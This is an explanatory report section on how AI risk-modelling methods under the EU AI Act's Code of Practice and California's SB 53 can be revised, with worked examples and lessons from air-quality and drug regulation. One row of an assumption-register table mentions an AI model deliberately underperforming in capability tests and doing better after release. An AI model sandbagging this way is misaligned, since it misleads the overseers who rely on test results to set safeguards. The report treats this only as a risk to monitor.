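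The Commission is much more willing to fix a format. It has drafted a template for the assessments of fundamental rights that some users of high-risk AI systems must carry out from December 2027. Once the template is final, these users will have to use it, and the Commission plans to turn it into an automated online tool, as Uuk reports. The template follows the list of contents in the Act and doesn't apply to the catastrophic risks of general-purpose models. If the AI Office produced a similar tool for the Code, its designers would have to decide which answers to allow for probability and severity. If they allowed only "moderate" and "critical", the tool would do more to fix a risk modelling method than anything the AI Office has published so far.

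## How methods can be revised, and how well that has worked

An unproven method does lasting damage only if nobody can replace it in time. European and Californian law allow methods to be revised in several ways, from a company's yearly check of its own framework to an amendment of the AI Act. Most of these are too new to have a track record, so the evidence on whether planned revision works comes mainly from older fields.

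| What can change | Who starts the change | How long it takes | Used by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code's text | The AI Office | A review at least every two years | Apparently not; the first review is due by July 2027 |
| A provider's framework | The provider | An assessment every 12 months, or sooner | Companies have revised public versions, but the assessments aren't public |
| The Act's computing threshold | The Commission | Three to six months for objections, after the Commission has drafted the change | Apparently not |
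| Harmonised standards | The Commission requests them and standards bodies write them | Usually years | Apparently none for these duties |
| The AI Act itself | The Commission proposes, then Parliament and Council decide | About eight months in 2025–26 | Once, on other matters |
| California's definitions | A state department recommends, then the legislature decides | Yearly recommendations | The first are due by 1 January 2027 |

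### Revising the Code

Article 56(8) of the AI Act, reproduced in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the review of codes "as appropriate" and "in particular in light of emerging standards", but sets no interval. The two-year limit comes from a European Commission Q&A, which lists new technology, a change in the risks, and experience with applying the Act as possible reasons for an update. A company or researcher can argue that one of these reasons applies, but cannot make the AI Office open a review.

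The Code's drafters wanted a more definite procedure. In a statement that Zacherl reproduces, they asked the Commission to present an updating mechanism together with the Code, including regular reviews with independent experts and, in very rare cases, emergency updates that could take effect immediately. The Commission adopted the review interval but said only that it may propose a streamlined process. *From Code to Compliance*, by the think tank interface, also lists an updating mechanism among the tasks on which the Code's success depends.

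The first version of the Code took about a year and drew on more than 1,400 participants and 1,600 written submissions. The drafters thought a review could be lighter than that. If one began in July 2027 and took half as long, it would finish in early 2028. The Commission and the member states would presumably then have to assess whether the new text was adequate, as they did in 2025. Digital Policy Alert notes that the Commission's favourable opinion that year allowed the Code to be adapted later.

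Even an emergency update couldn't bind a company that hadn't agreed to it. According to its General FAQ, the Commission will share any update with the signatories and invite them to sign it, so companies might work under different versions for a while. Guidance is faster. Signatories accept that they should read the safety chapter in line with any guidance from the AI Office, so officials could change what they expect under "state of the art" without reopening the text. But they could hardly use guidance to remove the requirement for capability tiers, because the text states it outright.

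### What a provider can change by itself

A signatory must assess its framework every 12 months after releasing a model, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. The assessment covers whether the signatory followed the framework and whether the framework suits the risks expected over the next year. If the signatory changes its framework, it must record how and why in a changelog and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. It doesn't need prior approval, so it could adopt a new risk modelling method within weeks.

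The Code gives companies less reason to look for a better method. It lists changes in how the company develops models, serious incidents, and changes in the risk itself as examples of grounds for assessing the framework early. It doesn't list the discovery of a better method, although the framework must stay "at least state-of-the-art". The rules for reports on individual models go further and treat a material improvement in evaluation methods as a ground for an update. But evaluation methods are ways of testing an AI model, so a better risk model counts only if it suggests that the old assessment was materially inaccurate.

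Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months. They can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, even if the methods for assessing it have.

Correcting an old assessment can be expensive when a company has relied on it for later models. If the earlier model loses its status as a safe reference, the company has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped. If five models rely on a single assessment from 2026 and an analyst finds a serious flaw in it in 2028, the company may have to reassess all five. A regulator would want that reassessment, but the prospect of it gives the company a reason not to look for flaws.

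The Code requires records that could help with revision. A provider must state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting a risk would no longer hold, and be able to justify its choice of a state-of-the-art method. It must also keep detailed descriptions of its tests and their results for at least ten years, but these might omit the raw data. The report has to include only five random samples from each relevant test, although the AI Office can ask for more. A researcher in 2030 could learn how a company scored a test in 2026 but might be unable to score it again by a better method.

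#### Equal or better results

One of the Code's recitals says that alternative means should count as advancing the state of the art if providers can show that they achieve "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" more efficiently. Recitals guide how people interpret the commitments but don't replace them. Providers would also need evidence of outcomes, which nobody has for catastrophes.

The Code's security rules apply the same idea in a more usable form. A provider may replace many of the listed measures with alternatives that achieve the stated objective, such as preventing anyone from copying an unreleased model to an unmanaged device. A tester can check whether an alternative meets that objective by trying to copy the model. The capability tiers for the four main risks have no such exception.

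### Changing the law and its numbers

The AI Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend this threshold when necessary to keep up with changes such as more efficient algorithms. It does so through a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block within three months, or six if they extend the period.

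The drafters of the Code said in July 2025 that the computation threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, although they had written the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They asked the Commission to consider raising the threshold or using criteria other than computation. The Commission's Q&A still gave the same figure after its latest update in July 2026, though much of the text evidently dates from the year before. The threshold affects how widely a risk modelling method spreads, even though it doesn't determine which method anyone uses. If dozens of smaller companies had to file reports, many would probably copy the methods of the first few to file.

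Legislators can move fairly quickly when a deadline is close. The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, and Parliament and the Council adopted them the following June, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*. The changes entered into force on 27 July 2026. This first substantive amendment postponed duties for high-risk AI systems but left those for general-purpose models on schedule, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment is only modest evidence that the EU could revise a risk method as quickly, because legislators can postpone a duty without agreeing on a replacement.

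Mondaq lists the lack of harmonised standards among the problems that led to the amendment. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on high-risk AI, and they missed the original deadline of April 2025. Standards for assessing catastrophic risk would probably be harder to write, because experts disagree about more of the subject.

A harmonised standard for general-purpose models could reopen the choice of method, because it wouldn't have to keep the Code's capability tiers and could start from expected harm instead. But it could also fix a method more firmly than the Code does, because it carries more legal weight and changing it would require another round of agreement. Whether it locks in a method depends largely on its wording. Requiring developers to multiply the probabilities of five specified steps would lock in a scenario template, while requiring that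 an independent team be able to reproduce the estimate within a factor of three would leave the choice open. The reproducibility requirement would test only reliability, though, not validity.

Under California's SB 53, the state reviews some of the law's definitions, while large developers review their own methods. From 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine the companies and models the law covers. The review doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk or ways of estimating it. Large developers must review their own frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company in California can therefore change its method quickly, but nobody is responsible for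 checking whether the industry's methods as a whole have fallen behind.

### Who decides what is state of the art

Most of the Code's flexibility depends on the phrase "state of the art", so it matters who decides what it covers. In their memo, Eder and colleagues propose letting scholars, civil society and independent experts suggest methods alongside providers. They would accept a claim that a method is state of the art if it survives scrutiny such as peer review or independent reproduction.

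Eder and colleagues propose that a method must be available, proportionate and verifiable. An available method is one that providers can use. A proportionate method offers the best balance between effectiveness and burden, with more demanding measures where the risk is high or uncertain. A verifiable method lets outsiders examine the evidence. The AI Office would look for gaps in current practice, collect evidence about possible solutions through secure channels, and decide whether a method meets the criteria. The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Commission, would give opinions on contested claims. A public register would list the methods that currently qualify, with sensitive details restricted.

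This would give a researcher with a better method somewhere to submit it, and companies wouldn't have to guess what officials think. But the criteria would be hard to apply to rival risk models. Suppose one provider uses nine human experts and another uses five simulated ones. Both methods are available, and the simulated experts could be preferred for their lower cost and greater reproducibility even though nobody had measured the most important difference, accuracy. Disagreements about effectiveness would be the hardest to settle, and Eder and colleagues recommend that the AI Office issue guidance on how to evaluate it.

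Experts also have interests in the outcome. At least four of the memo's seventeen authors have helped develop risk modelling methods that might compete for a place on the register. This is almost unavoidable in a small field, but the inventors of a contested method and their closest competitors shouldn't help judge it.

A register could itself create lock-in if companies came to regard listed methods as safe and unlisted ones as risky. The AI Office could reduce this danger by stating each method's uses and known weaknesses, and by removing each method after two years unless someone renews the case for it. Listing several methods for the same task would also help.

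### Updating when the evidence changes

According to Jackson and colleagues, the experts at the workshop on risk modelling didn't agree on how often to update risk models, but they generally agreed that a fixed schedule isn't enough. A much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, a fresh test result or the failure of a central assumption could each justify an update. If modellers followed only a schedule, they might wait too long when things change quickly and waste effort when nothing has changed.

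A hypothetical example shows how much scheduled reviews and monitoring can add to each other. Suppose a risk model is equally likely to become outdated at any point in the year. With only a yearly review, it then stays in use for six more months on average. If monitoring catches 70 percent of such changes within a month, and the rest wait for the yearly review, the average delay falls to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.5 months. With reviews every two years, the same monitoring would reduce the average delay from 12 months to 4.3, which is still shorter than the six months with a yearly review and no monitoring.

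Knowing when to update a risk model requires knowing what it assumes. Workshop participants suggested keeping a register of each assumption, the evidence for it, and how confident the modellers are in it. Part of the register for the ransomware case might look like this.

| Assumption | Evidence for it | Sign that it has failed | What to estimate again |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 groups carry out these attacks | Incident reports | Security firms count more than 75 | Number of attackers |
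| Filters stop most AI-written phishing emails | Tests on common filters | One campaign gets through at many companies | Chance of getting in |
| The AI model shows its full abilities in tests | Checks for deliberate underperformance | It does much better after release | Every figure based on its test scores |

The register lets modellers make small revisions. If the number of attackers changes, they can replace one estimate and keep the rest. The register also helps them notice when small revisions are no longer enough, for instance because attackers have started using a route that the risk model doesn't include.

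Someone has to watch for these signs, but the Code's drafters warned in 2025 that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following the frontier of AI development and considering what it meant for the Office's work. They recommended a foresight unit and a safety staff of 100. Uuk reports that by November 2026 the AI Office was presenting an overview of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's Advisory Forum. That looks like some progress, although Uuk's summaries of that meeting and the AI Board's meeting two days later mention no review of the Code.

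Companies are the first to see many of the signs that an assumption has failed, particularly in data on how people use their models, but reporting the failure can expose them to legal trouble. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend protecting companies that disclose risks in good faith. They mention NASA's aviation reporting system as an example of a neutral body to which people will report problems.

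### Several methods at once

Running several methods in parallel would let a regulator compare an old method with its possible replacement before anyone has to switch. But if companies can choose which result counts, they can pick the most lenient. Suppose three methods each have a 20 percent chance of passing a dangerous AI model and a 20 percent chance of stopping a safe one, and their errors are independent. If a model needs to pass only one of the three, a dangerous model has about a 49 percent chance of passing, while a safe one has less than a 1 percent chance of being stopped.

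| Rule | Dangerous model passes | Safe model is stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses one fixed method | 20% | 20% |
| The company may rely on any of the three | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| All three must pass the model | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| At least two must pass it | 10.4% | 10.4% |

Free choice of method makes dangerous releases more than twice as likely as one fixed method does, even though the methods themselves are no worse. Following the majority of the methods halves both kinds of error, but the benefit would be smaller in practice because methods that use the same benchmarks and experts tend to make the same mistakes.

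Frequent revision also lets a company try several new methods in private and adopt the one that gives the most convenient answer. The Code would require the company to explain the change in a changelog, but not to disclose the methods it rejected. It would be safer to make the company choose its method before it tests an AI model and report the old method's result as well. Jackson and colleagues note that risk thresholds registered in advance probably require simpler and more repeatable risk models than exploratory research does. Some of the methods that are best for understanding a risk may therefore work poorly in regulation.

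Reporting both results also keeps estimates from different years partly comparable. Suppose the old method puts expected yearly damage at €10 million in 2026 and €15 million in 2027, while the new method gives €40 million for 2027 and €50 million for 2028. Because the two series overlap in 2027, a reader can link them. Expected damage rose by a factor of 1.5 under the old method and then by 1.25 under the new one, so the 2028 level is about 1.9 times that of 2026. Statisticians link price indices in much the same way. The result is misleading if the two methods disagree about the trend as well as the level, so a longer overlap is safer.

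Somebody would have to interpret the disagreements. Workshop participants liked the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which draws on many independently developed models, but they also knew its weaknesses. Its need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer lower estimates, and AI companies and their home governments would have similar incentives.

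In 2024, Paskov and colleagues proposed a smaller institution, a standing EU taskforce on standards for evaluating general-purpose models. It would keep the standards current as models changed, whereas the existing Signatory Taskforce mainly helps companies apply the Code. A permanent group could revise a testing rule without waiting for a review of the whole Code. It would need members who weren't also selling evaluations, or it might defend the methods its members already use.

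### Holding a method back

Regulators can also avoid the need for revision by not requiring a method until it is ready. The EU did this when it dropped a draft requirement for forensic detection, which means checking unmarked pictures or text for traces of AI, from its code on AI-generated content.

Requiring everyone to use an immature detector could do harm. Suppose one image in ten comes from AI, and a detector catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 images, it would flag 90 AI images and 45 real ones, so a third of the flagged images would be real. The drafters avoided this by changing the text while it was still a draft, before companies had built systems to meet the requirement. Companies that find detection useful can still improve it.

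The Code for general-purpose models instead makes the estimate compulsory but accepts an answer as vague as "moderate". It could have followed the detection example by requiring scenarios and a list of assumptions and making the overall score optional. Companies would then have been less likely to produce a score just to fill a gap. The drawback is that a company might never estimate the probability, and the regulator would then learn nothing about how such estimates perform.

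A method that has been made optional also needs a way to become mandatory again. For detectors of AI-generated images, a regulator could announce in advance that it will reconsider requiring them once independent tests show a false alarm rate below, say, 0.1 percent. Testers can measure this rate because they know which images came from AI. For estimates of the risk of engineered pandemics, the regulator would have to base the condition on parts of the method, such as whether it correctly predicted the results of several uplift trials.

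### One request, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a company adds stronger safeguards against cyberattacks when its AI model solves half of a set of difficult hacking exercises. In January 2027, its analysts propose requiring the safeguards only if the model adds more than €500 million a year in expected damage. The current model solves 55 percent of the exercises, but the analysts estimate that it adds €120 million a year, mainly because defenders have improved. The new method would therefore relax the company's own obligations, so officials would have good reason to examine it closely.

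The company can start using the new risk model for analysis straight away. It updates its framework, explains the change and sends the document to the AI Office.

The request stalls when the company tries to use expected damage as its criterion for accepting risk, because for cyber offence the Code allows that only in addition to a capability tier. The company might propose a combined tier, which a model reaches if it solves at least 10 percent of the exercises and adds more than €500 million in expected damage. Every recent model would pass the 10 percent mark, so in practice the tier would depend only on the damage estimate. The AI Office could reasonably object that this is a capability tier in name only. It could also ask whether an estimate that depends on nine experts' opinions is "measurable", as the Code requires.

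The company could then cite the recital on alternative methods. It would have to show that the new criterion is at least as safe, but it has no record of outcomes under either criterion. A forecast of next year's ransomware attacks could provide some evidence, but only after a year's delay. Asking the AI Office to change the Code would probably take until 2028, and the company's competitors might oppose a change that favoured its method.

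Leaving the safety chapter is faster, but the Commission expects companies outside the Code to explain how their measures comply with the AI Act, for instance through an analysis of the gaps between those measures and the Code's. These companies may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A company that left to avoid the requirement for capability tiers would have to explain why it has none, and it would still need some capability threshold for California's SB 53.

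The company will probably keep the old threshold and run the risk model beside it. The risk model is still useful, because the Code lets the company add safeguards at once if the model reveals a danger that the threshold misses. The Code thus makes it easy to use a new risk model to tighten safeguards but hard to use one to relax them. This is sensible while the method remains unproven, but it becomes a problem if the evidence for the method improves and the rule stays the same.

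### What other fields have found

In planned adaptation, regulators arrange from the start to revise a rule and to gather the evidence for doing so. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, looked for such programmes in American environmental, health and safety regulation and found only a few.

Air pollution regulation is one of the better examples of revising methods. Since 1977, US law has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air quality standards every five years, with advice from independent scientists. The first particle standard, from 1971, covered airborne particles of almost any size. In 1987 the agency replaced it with a standard for particles small enough to reach the airways, and in 1997 it added another for still finer particles, which reach deep into the lungs. The agency changed what it measured as well as the permitted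 level, and AI risk methods may need the same kind of revision.

The agency usually missed the five-year deadline for reviewing the particle standards. It completed reviews in 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012, 2020 and 2024, and only the last came within five years of the one before. The 1997 revision followed a lawsuit by the American Lung Association over a missed deadline. The legal deadline was useful even when the agency missed it, because outsiders could sue. The AI Office's promise to review the Code every two years appears in an online Q&A, so outsiders would find it much harder to enforce.

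The 1997 standard also shows the value of keeping data. Critics disputed the health studies behind it, partly because outsiders couldn't examine the underlying records. The Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the motor industry fund jointly, obtained access and had independent researchers repeat the analysis. Their report in 2000 broadly confirmed the original findings. If AI companies keep only descriptions of their tests, researchers may be unable to settle a dispute about an old threshold by repeating the analysis.

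Drug regulation has a closer parallel to capability thresholds. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug early if it improves an indirect sign of health, on condition that the company later confirms a real benefit. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, largely because one trial had found fewer births before 37 weeks. In a larger trial reported in 2019, the drug neither reduced premature births nor helped the babies. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the manufacturer contested this and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

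The condition did lead to a trial, but the evidence took eight years to arrive, and the drug stayed approved for another four while the manufacturer contested its withdrawal. At the end of 2022, Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants early approval. An AI regulator could similarly require that a trial of an unproven threshold be under way before adopting it, and set a date on which the threshold lapses unless the evidence supports it. Companies would need to know which stricter rule applied after that date, because otherwise letting a weak threshold lapse could leave them with no threshold.
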